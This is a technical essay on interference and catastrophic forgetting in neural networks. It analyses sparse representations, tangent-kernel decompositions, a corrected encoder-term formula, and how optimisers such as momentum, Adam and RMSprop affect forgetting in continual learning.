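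Liu and colleagues searched a wide range of settings to get the best performance from the plain network, but they did not use the same optimiser for every representation. With sparse features, they trained the readout using ordinary updates with a decaying step size. With dense features, they used RMSprop, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Some of the difference in performance may therefore come from the optimiser.

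### Overlap and the value estimates

To check whether the sparse features reduced interference, Liu and colleagues chose five states spread across Puddle World and counted the units that were active for both states in each pair. The sparse network averaged 8.8 shared units out of 256, compared with 31.2 for dropout and 54.0 for the plain network. The weight penalties increased the overlap to 111.5 shared units for ℓ2 and 142.5 for ℓ1. These penalties shrink the weights, but a unit with small weights can still be slightly active almost everywhere.

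The value estimates followed a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues tracked the estimated value of the best action in each of five states while the agents learned. With the sparse and dropout features, the estimates kept their relative order and settled near the true values. With the other features, they were far from the true values and tended to fall together. The two-state example shows how this can happen when every step has a negative reward, since each downward correction also lowers the estimates used to compute later targets. The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it did not vary overlap on its own.

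Five states give only ten pairs to compare, and a count of shared units ignores how strongly the units respond. The thesis repeated the measurement on a grid of 121 states and also measured the cosine similarity between feature vectors, which equals the relative interference when the vectors have the same length. Dividing the average number of shared units by the average number of live units gives the approximate normalised overlap.

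| Task and features | Shared units | Live units | Normalised overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle World, sparse | 15.6 | 216.6 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Puddle World, plain | 56.4 | 176.6 | 32% | 0.80 |
| Mountain Car, sparse | 12.2 | 123.7 | 10% | 0.66 |
| Mountain Car, plain | 109.6 | 212.7 | 52% | 0.68 |

In Puddle World, all the measures favour the sparse network. In Mountain Car, it has about a ninth as many shared units as the plain network but almost the same cosine similarity. If two non-negative vectors have a cosine of 0.66, their shared units account on average for at least about two thirds of the vectors' squared length. The sparse network removed many weak overlaps but kept the strong ones, which matter most to a linear readout.

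The similar cosines weaken the claim that sparsity helped in Mountain Car by reducing interference. Liu remarks in the thesis that the representations seemed to control the car about equally well, which would fit this result, but also describes the plain network as poor on all four tasks. Averages over the whole grid may also hide differences in the states the agents visited most.

### A penalty with a floor

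Liu and colleagues obtained their sparse features by adding a penalty to the loss during the first stage of training. For each unit j, the training algorithm computes the mean activation m over a batch of inputs and compares it with a target β, such as 0.1. The penalty is

log(m/β) + β/m − 1 if m > β, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm sums the penalties for all units and multiplies the total by a constant that sets their weight relative to the prediction error. The penalty formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case exponential distributions with means β and m. The exponential distribution suits ReLU activations because it covers the non-negative numbers and puts most of its probability near zero.

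The unclipped version also applies the formula below the target. With a target of β = 0.1, a unit with a mean activation of twice the target (0.2) receives a penalty of 0.19, while a unit at half the target (0.05) receives 0.31. The penalty grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so it pushes units below the target to become more active. In Puddle World, it raised the average overlap from 54.0 shared units in the plain network to 71.4. The agents still learned something on all four tasks, but noticeably less than with the clipped version.

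Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising for an exact level of sparsity. A comparison in the thesis points more specifically to the penalty's steep rise near zero. The thesis also reports results for penalties derived from Gaussian distributions, which reduce to ½(m − μ)² for a target mean μ. With μ = 0.1, a completely silent unit (m = 0) receives a penalty of only 0.005. Both the clipped and unclipped Gaussian versions performed well on all the tasks, although the unclipped one learned more slowly in Puddle World.

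Even the clipped penalty does not guarantee sparsity, because it limits a unit's mean activation, not how many inputs activate it. A unit can meet a target of 0.1 by responding with strength 1 to a tenth of the inputs or with strength 0.1 to all of them. In a ReLU network, training could halve every feature and double every readout weight without changing any output. Repeating this would eventually reduce the penalty to zero, but every unit would still respond to the same inputs and the cosine similarities would stay the same. The trained networks did become sparse, although the penalty did not require it.

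The penalty also does not prevent dead units, because the clipped penalty is zero for a unit that never responds. The thesis argues, however, that the method avoids dead units by making each unit sparsely active over its lifetime. In Puddle World the sparse network did have more live units than the plain one, but in Mountain Car fewer than half of its 256 units were alive, compared with 213 in the plain network.

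### Sparser features that worked less well

Liu and colleagues also tested four other ways to make a representation sparse. A k-sparse network keeps only the k largest activations for each input. A winner-take-all network keeps only each unit's strongest responses across a batch of training inputs. The other two apply the ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty to the activations instead of the weights.

| Method | Shared units, Puddle World | Shared units, Mountain Car | Control performance |
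|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped penalty | 8.8 | 16.8 | Good on all four tasks |
| k-sparse | 61.8 | 36.6 | Ineffective |
| Winner-take-all | 6.5 | 24.8 | Ineffective |
| ℓ2 on activations | 3.8 | 30.0 | Good except in Catcher |
| ℓ1 on activations | 0.4 | 10.5 | Good only early in Mountain Car |

The k-sparse networks tended to have dead units and often discarded activations large enough to matter. Their high overlap in Puddle World shows that limiting the number of active units does not make different inputs use different units. The other three methods had less overlap in Puddle World than the clipped penalty, but only ℓ2 on activations came close to its performance in control.

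Low overlap is not enough to make features useful for control. In Catcher, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on activations left only 2% to 3% of units active for a typical input, which Liu and colleagues suggest may explain the poor results there. In Puddle World, these penalties made many units respond only in very small regions. Such features lose most of the generalisation between nearby states, and an input that activates no units has K(z, z) = 0, so the readout cannot correct its estimate there unless it has a bias.

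### What the frozen encoder leaves untested

After the first stage, every learner in these comparisons was a linear approximator. The study therefore supports using frozen sparse features for online control but does not test features that keep learning. The encoder also learned under easier conditions than the readout, because it trained on a fixed batch of data that covered much of the state space.

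Liu and colleagues chose this design to separate the value of sparse features from the difficulty of training a whole network online. For use outside the experiment, they recommend learning the features incrementally on the agent's task. The thesis lists sparse activations throughout a multi-layer network as future work, with the caution that applying the penalty to every layer might make the network ineffective. Later researchers used the same regulariser while the features were still being learned.

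Freezing the encoder also limits what the readout can learn when the task changes. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a small maze, froze their encoders and tested whether the features helped new agents reach any of 173 goals. The encoders used either ReLU or the fuzzy tiling activation, which spreads each value over 20 bins and leaves most of them at zero. The sparse fuzzy-tiling features helped consistently, while ReLU features helped mainly when the new goal was similar to the old one.

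These benefits appeared only when a network with two hidden layers learned on top of the frozen features. With a linear readout, none of the frozen encoders beat an agent that learned all its layers from scratch. The features that transferred best had medium sparsity, not the highest. Liu and colleagues' agents had an easier transfer task because their encoders had learned to predict values in the same environments that the agents later had to control.

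## What changes when the hidden layers learn too

Training the encoder lets the features adapt to a new task, but it also adds a second source of interference. An update for one input now changes both the weights that produce the features and the weights that combine them, and either change can alter the output for another input. The tangent kernel separates the two effects.

### The kernel of a network with one hidden layer

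Take a network with one layer of hidden units and a single output. Unit j has a vector of incoming weights v_j, a bias b_j and an output weight u_j. For an input x, it computes the sum h_j(x) = v_j · x + b_j and applies the activation function σ. The readout then forms

f(x) = Σ_j u_j σ(h_j(x)).

Write σ′ for the slope of the activation function. The chain rule gives the gradient of the output for each kind of weight:

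- For the output weight u_j, it is the activation σ(h_j(x)).
- For the bias b_j, it is u_j σ′(h_j(x)), because a small rise in the bias passes through the slope and then through the output weight.
- For the incoming weight from input component i, it is u_j σ′(h_j(x)) x_i, the same quantity scaled by the input component.

The kernel multiplies each gradient at x by the corresponding gradient at z and adds up the products. The output weights contribute the inner product of the activations. The biases contribute Σ_j u_j² σ′(h_j(x)) σ′(h_j(z)), and the incoming weights contribute the same sum multiplied by x · z. Altogether,

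K(x, z) = Σ_j σ(h_j(x)) σ(h_j(z)) + (x · z + 1) Σ_j u_j² σ′(h_j(x)) σ′(h_j(z)).

The first part, the readout term, is the whole kernel of a linear approximator. The rest, the encoder term, exists only because the hidden layer learns. It depends on the raw inputs, the squared output weights and the slopes, but not on the activations.

The factor x · z + 1 can be large. For two black-and-white images with 50 white pixels in common, it is 51, whatever they depict. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network grows without limit as its inputs grow. Adding one layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, keeps the kernel below a fixed bound, both for an input with itself and between any two inputs. The relative interference between two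 inputs can still be high.

### The objection to sparse activations

Lan and Mahmood derived this two-part kernel in 2023 and concluded that sparse representations are less useful once the encoder learns. Sparse activations make the readout term small for dissimilar inputs, but they don't guarantee that the encoder term is small too. With Gautham Vasan, they restated the argument for reinforcement learning in 2025. Their remedy is an activation function whose value and slope are both near zero over most of its range.

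The formula printed in both papers contains a mistake. It takes the squared output weights out of the sum and gives the encoder term as

(x · z + 1) · (Σ_j u_j²) · (Σ_j σ′(h_j(x)) σ′(h_j(z))).

The second-to-last line of the proof correctly multiplies each output weight by its own unit's slope, but the last step wrongly replaces the sum of these products with a product of two sums. For two units whose output weights and slopes are all 1, the correct sum is 1 + 1 = 2, while the printed version gives 2 × 2 = 4. *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random Network* (2020), which calculates one layer's part of the kernel for a different purpose, keeps the squared weights inside the sum.

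Lan and Mahmood's conclusion still holds after the correction, because neither version of the encoder term contains the activations. But the printed version is an unreliable measure of interference. When no slope is negative, it can only overstate the size of the encoder term. When slopes can have either sign, it can also be zero even when there is interference. For example, if the output weights are 1 and 2 and the products of the slopes are 1 and −1, the printed sums give 5 × 0 = 0, while the correct sum is 1 − 4 = −3.

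### Zero activation with a steep slope

Lan and colleagues illustrate the objection with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. For a numerical example, we can compare the inputs 0 and 1 in a single unit whose incoming and output weights are 1 and whose bias is 0.

The activations are tanh(0) = 0 and tanh(1) = 0.76, so their product is zero and the readout term vanishes. The slopes are 1 at the input 0 and 0.42 at the input 1. Since x · z = 0, the factor in front of the sum is 1, and the kernel is

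K(0, 1) = 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.42 = 0.42.

The kernel of the input 1 with itself is 0.93. An update that raises the output at 1 by 0.1 therefore raises the output at 0 by about 0.045, although the two inputs have no activation overlap. All the interference here comes from the change in the bias, which shifts the unit's response to every input.

Tanh is an especially bad case because its slope equals 1 minus the square of its activation. A penalty that pushes tanh activations towards zero also pushes the slopes towards their maximum, so it reduces the readout term and can increase the encoder term. Whether sparsity helps depends on what the slope does where the activation is zero:

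| Activation function | Where its value is zero | Slope there |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | at every negative input | 0 |
| Sigmoid | nearly zero at very negative inputs | nearly 0 |
| Tanh | only at 0 | 1 |
| ELU | only at 0 | 1 |

ELU matches ReLU for positive inputs but curves smoothly down toward −1 for negative ones. For a sigmoid unit with activation a, the slope is a(1 − a), so it approaches zero as the activation does, but slowly. At an activation of 0.1, the slope is still 0.09, more than a third of its maximum of 0.25.

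In a larger network, the misplaced sum can make the formula greatly overstate interference. Suppose a network has 1,000 tanh units, each with a squared output weight of 0.001. One input, z, drives 50 of the units to an activation of 0.5, and another input, x, drives a different 50 to 0.5. For each input, all other activations are zero. Let x · z and z · z both equal 1. The correct formula gives K(x, z) = 1.95 and K(z, z) = 14.5, a relative interference of 13%. The printed formula gives 99%.

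Even with the right formula, the relative interference is 13%, while a linear approximator with the same features would have none. The 13% figure also depends on the output weights, which change during training. If those weights doubled, the encoder term would quadruple and the relative interference would rise to 38%.

### A single hidden layer of ReLU units

The objection applies differently to ReLU, the usual choice in work on sparse representations. When a ReLU unit's input sum is negative, its activation and slope are both zero. If no unit is active for both x and z, every product in the readout and encoder terms is zero, so the kernel is zero even though all the weights are trainable.

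Sparsity therefore gives a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units the same first-order protection as a linear approximator if the active sets are disjoint. French claimed in 1991 that backpropagation barely changes the weights into and out of an inactive unit. This is correct for ReLU units, but it holds for sigmoid units only when their activations are very close to zero, and it fails for the incoming weights of tanh units. As with a linear approximator, an output bias would still add 1 to the kernel between any two inputs.

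The protection is exact for a small enough step, because units that are off for x stay off. A larger step, or many small ones, can switch them on.

When the active sets do overlap, training the encoder changes which overlaps matter. A ReLU unit that is active for both inputs contributes

σ(h_j(x)) σ(h_j(z)) + (x · z + 1) u_j²

to the kernel. Its slope is 1 however weak its response is. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.01 for both inputs and an output weight of 1, and x · z is 1. It adds only 0.0001 to the readout term but 2 to the encoder term. With a frozen encoder, this overlap would be negligible.

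The number of shared units, a crude measure when features are frozen, is therefore more informative when the encoder learns. Liu's sparse network removed many weak overlaps in Mountain Car, but they had little effect on a linear readout. If the network had also trained the units' incoming weights, removing those overlaps could have reduced interference, depending on the output weights of the units that remained shared.

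A penalty on activation size can also move interference from the readout to the encoder. If training lowers the penalty by halving a unit's activation and doubling its output weight, the unit's contribution to the readout term falls to a quarter of its previous value and its contribution to the encoder term quadruples.

Training the hidden layers can also change the sign of the interference. With a fixed encoder and non-negative features, the kernel is never negative, so an update moves the other outputs in the same direction or not at all. With a trained ReLU layer, the encoder term is negative whenever two inputs share active units and x · z is below −1.

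### A second layer brings the interference back

One more trained layer is enough to restore Lan and Mahmood's objection for ReLU. Consider a network whose input x is a single number. The first layer multiplies it by a weight w, which gives h = wx. The second layer has two ReLU units:

- Unit A computes relu(h − 1.5).
- Unit B computes relu(1.5 − h).

Both output weights are 1 and w starts at 1, so the network initially computes the distance between x and 1.5. Only unit B is active at input 1, and only unit A is active at input 2, each with a value of 0.5. The top-layer features therefore don't overlap, so neither the output weights nor the two units' weights and biases contribute to K(1, 2).

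The weight w, however, affects the output for both inputs. At input 1, raising w slightly moves h closer to the threshold of 1.5, so the output falls at a rate of 1. At input 2, h moves away from the threshold twice as fast, so the output rises at a rate of 2. The product of these two gradients, −1 × 2 = −2, is the whole kernel between the inputs.

The kernel of the input 1 with itself adds up the squared gradients of the weights that matter there:

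| Weight | Gradient at the input 1 | Square |
|---|---|---|
| w in the first layer | −1 | 1 |
| Incoming weight of unit B | 1 | 1 |
| Bias of unit B | 1 | 1 |
| Output weight of unit B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | 3.25 |

The relative interference is −2/3.25, or −0.62. Suppose we update the network to raise the output at 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The update lowers w from 1 to 0.969 and adjusts the weights of unit B. It also lowers the output at 2 from 0.5 to 0.44, even though it changes none of unit A's weights.

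Freezing w reduces K(1, 2) to zero. The kernel at input 1 is still 2.25, so the network can keep correcting its error there through unit B. Replacing the linear first layer with relu(wx) would leave every number unchanged, because h is positive for both inputs.

### Which weights a sparse layer protects

The example follows from a general formula. For a weight that connects a unit to one in the next layer, the gradient of the output is a product of two numbers. One is the activation of the lower unit. The other is the backward signal at the upper unit, meaning how fast the output changes as the sum entering that unit rises. Adding up over all the weights between two layers therefore gives one inner product multiplied by another. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, write the kernel of a deep network in this form:

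K(x, z) = Σ over layers of (overlap of activations entering the layer) × (overlap of backward signals in the layer).

Biases add 1 to each activation overlap, as they did in the network with one hidden layer.

A unit's backward signal includes its slope as a factor, so an inactive ReLU unit has zero activation and zero backward signal. Suppose x and z share no active unit in some layer. The weights leading out of that layer then contribute nothing to interference because the layer's activations do not overlap. The weights and biases leading into it also contribute nothing, because its backward signals do not overlap. The biases of the next layer up can still contribute, since their gradients do not include the activations below as a factor.

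Lower layers are also exposed to interference, because different units in the top layer can depend on the same weights below. The backward signal at a lower unit combines the signals from all the units above it that are active for the current input. In the example, the signal reaches w through unit B for one input and through unit A for the other.

If Liu and colleagues had trained all the layers of their network online, disjoint active sets among its 256 top units would have protected the readout weights and the 8,448 weights and biases leading into those units from the 32 units below. In Mountain Car, where the state is two numbers, only the first layer's 96 weights and biases would have remained exposed. These could still cause interference, because each can affect the output for many states. In the two-unit example, one of the seven weights caused all the interference.

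Freezing the whole encoder is therefore stricter than the theory requires. A designer could freeze only the layers below the sparse one and let the sparse layer keep learning. This would make thousands more weights adjustable without adding first-order interference between inputs with disjoint active sets.

### Cancellation in wide random networks

The two-unit example proves that interference can arise in the layers below a sparse layer, but it is an extreme case because its first layer has only one weight. In a wide network with random weights, the lower layers are much better protected. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) gives the standard recursion for the infinite-width limit. For each added layer, the recursion multiplies the kernel of the layers below by the average product of the new layer's slopes, then adds the overlap of the new layer's outputs. If the new layer's slopes never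 overlap, that product is zero and the layers below contribute nothing to the kernel.

The example violates this rule because the weights entering its two units are 1 and −1 on the same input, so they are exact opposites. Random weight vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the backward signals that arrive through different top units have a small inner product. In a lower layer of n units, their overlap is typically about 1/√n of a signal's overlap with itself, which is about 18% for the 32 units in Liu and colleagues' first layer and about 3% for 1,000 units.

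Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, express the same idea through paths. A path runs from one input component through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, and it is active if all its ReLU units are on. They proved that in a very wide network with suitable random weights and fixed on/off patterns, the kernel for inputs x and z is proportional to x · z times the number of paths active for both. If the inputs share no active units in even one hidden layer, no path is active for both, so the kernel is zero.

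This count also gives zero for the two-unit example, because no path is active for both inputs. The true kernel is −2 because two different paths pass through the same weight w. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's exact formula for a network of any width includes such pairs of paths, which drop out only in the limit of infinite width.

Their theorem also requires the weights to be independent of the on/off patterns and the patterns to stay fixed. Ordinary training changes both together. To find out what the patterns contribute, Lakshminarayanan and Singh took them from one network and used them to switch units on and off in a second, whose weights they trained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one convolutional architecture reached these accuracies:

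| On/off patterns | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 67.1% |
| Copied from a trained network and fixed | 79.7% |
| Learned together with the weights, as in an ordinary ReLU network | 80.3% |

Fixing random patterns loses most of the benefit of learning features. Fixing learned patterns lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the second network starts from fresh random weights, so it meets the theorem's independence condition when training begins. This resembles Liu and colleagues' two-stage method, except that training can still change the weights in every layer of the second network. But Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on all classes at once, so their results show that a network with fixed patterns can classify accurately, not that fixing the patterns reduces forgetting.

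### Interference when the features move

Training the hidden layers adds terms to the kernel and can also change the features from which the kernel is built. The first effect can occur with very little of the second. In the lazy regime, a very wide network trains every layer, but each weight moves so little that the features hardly change, and the encoder term is present but stays nearly constant. In the rich regime, the features change substantially.

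Graldi and colleagues moved a network between these regimes with a single parameter that scales the output and the learning rate together. They trained a residual network, whose layers add corrections to a running signal, on CIFAR-10 split into successive tasks. When the parameter was small, the features barely changed and the network forgot little. Above a threshold, both feature change and forgetting rose sharply, and the two were strongly correlated across networks of different widths.

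The networks with the least feature learning forgot least but learned each new task less well. Final accuracy was highest at an intermediate setting, about a tenth of the value that defined the rich regime. When the same network was trained on all the classes together, more feature learning was always better.

These experiments also test the idea that cancellation protects wide networks. Extra width reduced forgetting when it made the network lazier, but not when Graldi and colleagues scaled the network so that its features kept changing. We would expect this if training correlates weights that were independent at the start, although the study did not measure those correlations directly.

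Two things limit what the result implies for sparse networks. The features were not designed to be sparse, so the experiment concerns feature learning in general. The learning rate also grew with the square of the parameter, and Graldi and colleagues suggest that the sharp rise in feature movement may have occurred because the rate was too large.

On a larger image set divided into tasks of 40 classes each, more feature learning eventually reduced forgetting. The features learned on the first task seemed to suit the later ones, so they needed less change. An encoder that learns useful features early can therefore behave almost like a fixed one.

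### Sparsity in every layer

The layer-by-layer formula suggests that making every hidden layer sparse is a more thorough defence. If two inputs share no active ReLU unit in any hidden layer, neither their backward signals in the encoder nor their top activations overlap. Every term in the kernel is then zero, except for the term from an output bias, for any width and any weights.

Making every other hidden layer sparse would almost be enough to prevent interference. A connecting weight contributes no interference between two inputs if they activate disjoint sets of units in at least one of the two layers it connects. In a network with three hidden layers, sparsity in the first and third would protect all the connecting weights and leave only the second layer's biases exposed. The first hidden layer must be sparse because raw inputs usually overlap.

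*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) states a comparable result for a different architecture. These networks have a learned function on each connection instead of a fixed activation function on each unit, and each learned function is nonzero only over a limited range of inputs. If no learned function is active for both an old and a new task, training on the new task leaves the loss on the old one exactly unchanged. Otherwise, forgetting has an upper bound that adds up over the layers and grows in proportion to the largest overlap between the tasks.

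Complete separation is rarely practical, but partial separation in several layers can compound. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the number of paths active for both of two inputs is the product of the numbers of active units they share in each layer. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, if each input activates 50 random units in each of the first two layers and 10 in the third, two inputs share 25, 25 and 1 active units on average. They therefore share about 625 paths from each input component, or 2.5% of the 25,000 active for a single input. With 10 active units in every layer, they share about one path in 1,000, or 0.1%.

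These percentages describe interference only when the weights are random enough for different paths to cancel. A more cautious estimate treats each layer separately. If two inputs share 10% of their active units in the first hidden layer, and all backward signals are the same size, the overlap between the two inputs' signals in that layer is at most 10% of a signal's overlap with itself. This limit holds even if training has aligned the signals perfectly. Sparsity in later layers does not provide this limit if the first layer is dense.

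In practice, the simplest method is to keep only the k largest activations in each layer. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) does this in every hidden layer of a network trained end to end, and adds a context signal that influences which units stay active. Each input then updates only a small part of the network. According to *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space of Neural Activations* (2022), the same dominant units can recur across tasks, so it applies a form of dropout between tasks that encourages new tasks to use other units.

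That paper also notes that activations can span a layer's whole space even when each has only one nonzero unit. A task's inputs may together use every unit in the layer. An input from the old task and one from the new task would then seldom interfere, but training on the whole new task could still overwrite weights throughout the layer.

The main drawback of making every layer sparse is that different inputs can share less of what the network learns. The lower layers of an image classifier are useful largely because many kinds of image contain the same edges and textures. If unrelated images had to use separate units in the first layer, the network would have to learn those patterns repeatedly, much as a lookup table has to learn each entry separately. Lan and Mahmood had a related problem when they used their own activation function, which is sparse in both value and slope, in every layer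 of a network for classifying handwritten digits. Performance fell, and they thought this was probably because the network became less able to learn. From then on, they used the function only in the last hidden layer, which leaves the layers below exposed to the kind of interference shown in the two-unit example.

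## How protection erodes over many updates

The tangent kernel describes the effect of one small update at the current weights. A linear approximator keeps the same kernel throughout training, but each update to a trained encoder can change which inputs activate a unit.

### Units that switch on

For example, a unit that computes relu(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −1 is active only for inputs above 1. We fix its output weight at 1 to keep the arithmetic short. At x = 1.5 its value is 0.5. At x = 0.9 its value and slope are both zero, so K(0.9, 1.5) = 0.

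Suppose an update at 1.5 raises the output there. The gradient is 1.5 for the weight and 1 for the bias, so a step size of 0.1 gives w = 1.15 and b = −0.9. The output at 1.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.825. The output at 0.9 also rises, from 0 to relu(1.035 − 0.9) = 0.135, although the kernel predicted no change there.

The threshold has moved from 1 to about 0.78, so the unit is now active for every input in between. The kernel between 0.9 and 1.5 is now 0.9 × 1.5 + 1 = 2.35, so the relative interference is 72%. Smaller steps only postpone this. With ten steps of a tenth the size, the unit stays off at 0.9 for the first four steps, turns on at the fifth and reaches the same 0.135 by the tenth. How long the protection lasts depends on how far the unit's sum is below zero and how far the weights move in total, and neither quantity appears in the kernel or in a count of shared units.

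Networks that keep only the k largest activations have a further weakness, because whether a unit is active depends on all the others. If an update for z strengthens a unit that ranked just below the k largest for x, that unit can replace one of x's active units and make the output at x jump. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory Is a Continual Learner*, reduce the jump by subtracting the (k+1)-th largest activation from the k largest, so that a unit enters the active set at zero. In their tests, this caused much less forgetting than keeping the k largest activations at full strength and setting the rest to zero. They attribute the gain to smaller, input-dependent updates and to more units staying in use, not to the smoother change of active set, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that smoother change.

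The active set can also change when the sparse layer's weights stay fixed, because training the layers below changes its inputs. Bricken and colleagues got good results with a sparse layer on top of a frozen image encoder. When they trained the two together in initial experiments, many units died and the network failed to learn continually. They believe this happened mainly because the sparse layer's inputs kept changing.

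### Momentum and inactive weights

So far each gradient has moved the weights once. Most optimisers spread the movement over later steps. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a running average m of past gradients and moves the weights along that average:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then w ← w − αm.

With momentum β = 0.9, a gradient produces 10% of its total movement on its own step, 9% on the next, and 8.1% on the one after. The movement continues whether or not the unit is still active, reaching about half its total by the seventh step and 90% by the twenty-second.

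In the example above, suppose the same total movement comes through momentum. The learner receives the input 1.5 once and then only the input 0.5, for which the unit is off and adds no new gradient. Momentum still keeps raising the weight and bias. On the sixth step the unit switches on for the input 0.9, even though the learner is still training only on 0.5.

A linear approximator can't be damaged this way, because its output at x changes only through products φ(x) · φ(z). Momentum alters when each product takes effect but cannot make a zero product nonzero. It can still delay the effect of x's own gradients. After the learner leaves x, the weights that x uses keep moving for a while, which may complete the last corrections or carry the output past its target. In a deep network, this leftover movement also affects incoming weights, so it can change which units are active for inputs that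 never shared an active unit with the input that caused it.

Weight decay erodes protection in both linear approximators and deep networks. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, including the weights an old input depends on, regardless of how the features are arranged.

Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, worked out how much the delay matters in a linear model whose inputs are nonzero with probability p. When a batch contains no active example, the gradient vanishes but the weights drift along the old average. Two time scales compete. The average retains a gradient for about 1/(1 − β) steps, and learning takes about 1/(αp) steps to reduce the error by a constant factor. Their ratio is

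ω² = αp / (1 − β).

If a feature is present in one example in a hundred, the learning rate is 0.1 and β is 0.9, learning takes about 1,000 steps and the momentum average spans ten. The ratio of ten to 1,000 gives an ω² of 0.01. As ω² approaches zero, momentum drops out of the paper's equations and the error follows the same path as under plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. Above 1/4, the idealised error overshoots and oscillates. The drift is therefore harmless when a linear model learns a rare feature slowly. However, the paper's model has one fixed target and does not measure forgetting.

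Their definition also multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, a factor many implementations omit. Without it, momentum of 0.9 makes the total movement ten times as large at the same learning rate.

### Stale momentum

Bricken and colleagues describe a problem in sparse networks that they call "stale momentum". In their example, a unit is active for three batches, inactive for ten and then active again. During the gap, its weights keep changing according to an increasingly outdated average of past gradients, and the same average distorts the new update when the unit becomes active again. Where only the k most active units learn, a unit that drifts out of the top k for every input receives no more gradients and cannot recover.

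They compared four optimisers on a network with 1,000 hidden units, of which ten were active at a time. The network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, from features that a frozen encoder had extracted. Its final accuracy over all ten classes was:

| Optimiser | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 63% |
| With momentum | 54% |
| Adam | 23% |
| RMSprop | 20% |

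A network that correctly classified all examples from the last two classes and no others would score 20%. The drop from 63% to 54% may partly reflect larger total weight changes, since this version of momentum adds each new gradient at full size. However, with an added penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks, momentum did slightly better than plain gradient descent.

RMSprop came last even though it does not move inactive weights, so the drift of inactive weights is not the whole explanation. RMSprop divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and this average decays towards zero while a weight receives no gradient. If the decay rate is 0.99, the first new gradient adds a hundredth of its square to the average. The divisor is then about a tenth of the gradient, so the update is about 10 whatever the gradient's size, compared with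 1 for a steady gradient. In a test with a single weight and gradients of 0.2, Bricken and colleagues measured updates of about 10 for RMSprop and 1 for Adam. They concluded that these spikes did more harm than the drift.

Adam's updates to a unit spike after a long silence because the divisor, which is based on a running average of squared gradients, has decayed and takes in the new gradient slowly. One account is wrong on this point, since it attributes the spikes to a divisor that stays large during the silence, which would shrink the update. At a decay rate of 0.99 the average halves every 69 steps, so a gap of ten batches hardly matters. But a unit that serves an old task may stay silent for a whole later task, and it then gets its largest updates when a new input first activates it.

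When the encoder is frozen, such a spike makes one output weight overshoot, which disturbs the output for every input that activates the unit. When the encoder is trained, the spike also moves the unit's threshold a long way in one step.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to translate another network's activations into a sparse code and back. The paper uses SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that updates a weight and its running averages only when the corresponding feature is active. Bricken and colleagues expected such optimisers to stop the drift but not the spikes. The arithmetic is more favourable to SparseAdam, because the divisor does not decay if the average of squared gradients freezes while the feature is inactive. But the old direction still makes up nine tenths of the average of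 gradients at the first update after the gap.

The ranking of optimisers does not hold for networks in general. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained ordinary shallow networks on two classes of handwritten digits, then on two others, then on the first two again. Networks trained with RMSprop kept by far the most accuracy on the first pair, while those trained with plain gradient descent relearned it fastest. Networks trained with Adam were often especially prone to forgetting. Ashley and colleagues recommend measuring both retention and relearning, and advise against using activation overlap as the only measure of forgetting.

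### How far features move

Even a perfect optimiser leaves the features free to move. For two tasks and a squared-error loss, Graldi and colleagues derive the rate at which the loss on the first task grows during training on the second:

rate of forgetting = −Σ Δ(x) · K_t(x, z) · Δ(z).

The sum runs over old inputs x and new inputs z, and Δ is the target minus the output. The subscript t means the kernel is evaluated at time t. If the encoder is still being trained, the kernel between two inputs can start at zero and become large halfway through the second task.

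Their main experiment isolates the encoder's contribution unusually well. The network learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes, with a separate readout for each task, so training on a later task never changed an earlier task's readout weights. Any forgetting had to come from the shared layers below. Training used plain gradient descent without momentum or weight decay, which also rules out stale gradients. Each task lasted five passes through its data, and the results are averages over five runs at each setting.

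They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25% and one from 100% to 80% as 20%. To measure feature movement, they recorded a task's activations in every block of the network after training on that task and again during later tasks. They compared the two sets of activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the similarities between inputs are preserved, and defined movement as 1 − CKA. Movement and forgetting were correlated (p < 10⁻³⁰).

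CKA ignores the order of the units, but a readout from a sparse code depends on that order. If two units swapped features, 1 − CKA would be zero, yet their readout weights would multiply the wrong features. CKA can therefore miss changes in active sets that would ruin an old readout.

The best setting between lazy and feature-learning behaviour was the same at every width tested, up to 4,096, but shifted towards more feature learning when successive tasks were more similar. The researchers varied the similarity by shuffling a larger or smaller share of the pixels in images of handwritten digits for each task, and found that similar tasks changed the features less.

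In the standard parameterisation, where extra width makes a network lazier, longer training increased feature movement and forgetting, and reduced the benefit of width. A network that is effectively lazy during a short experiment may not stay lazy over a long stream of data. Extra depth can also increase feature movement unless the layers are scaled to compensate.

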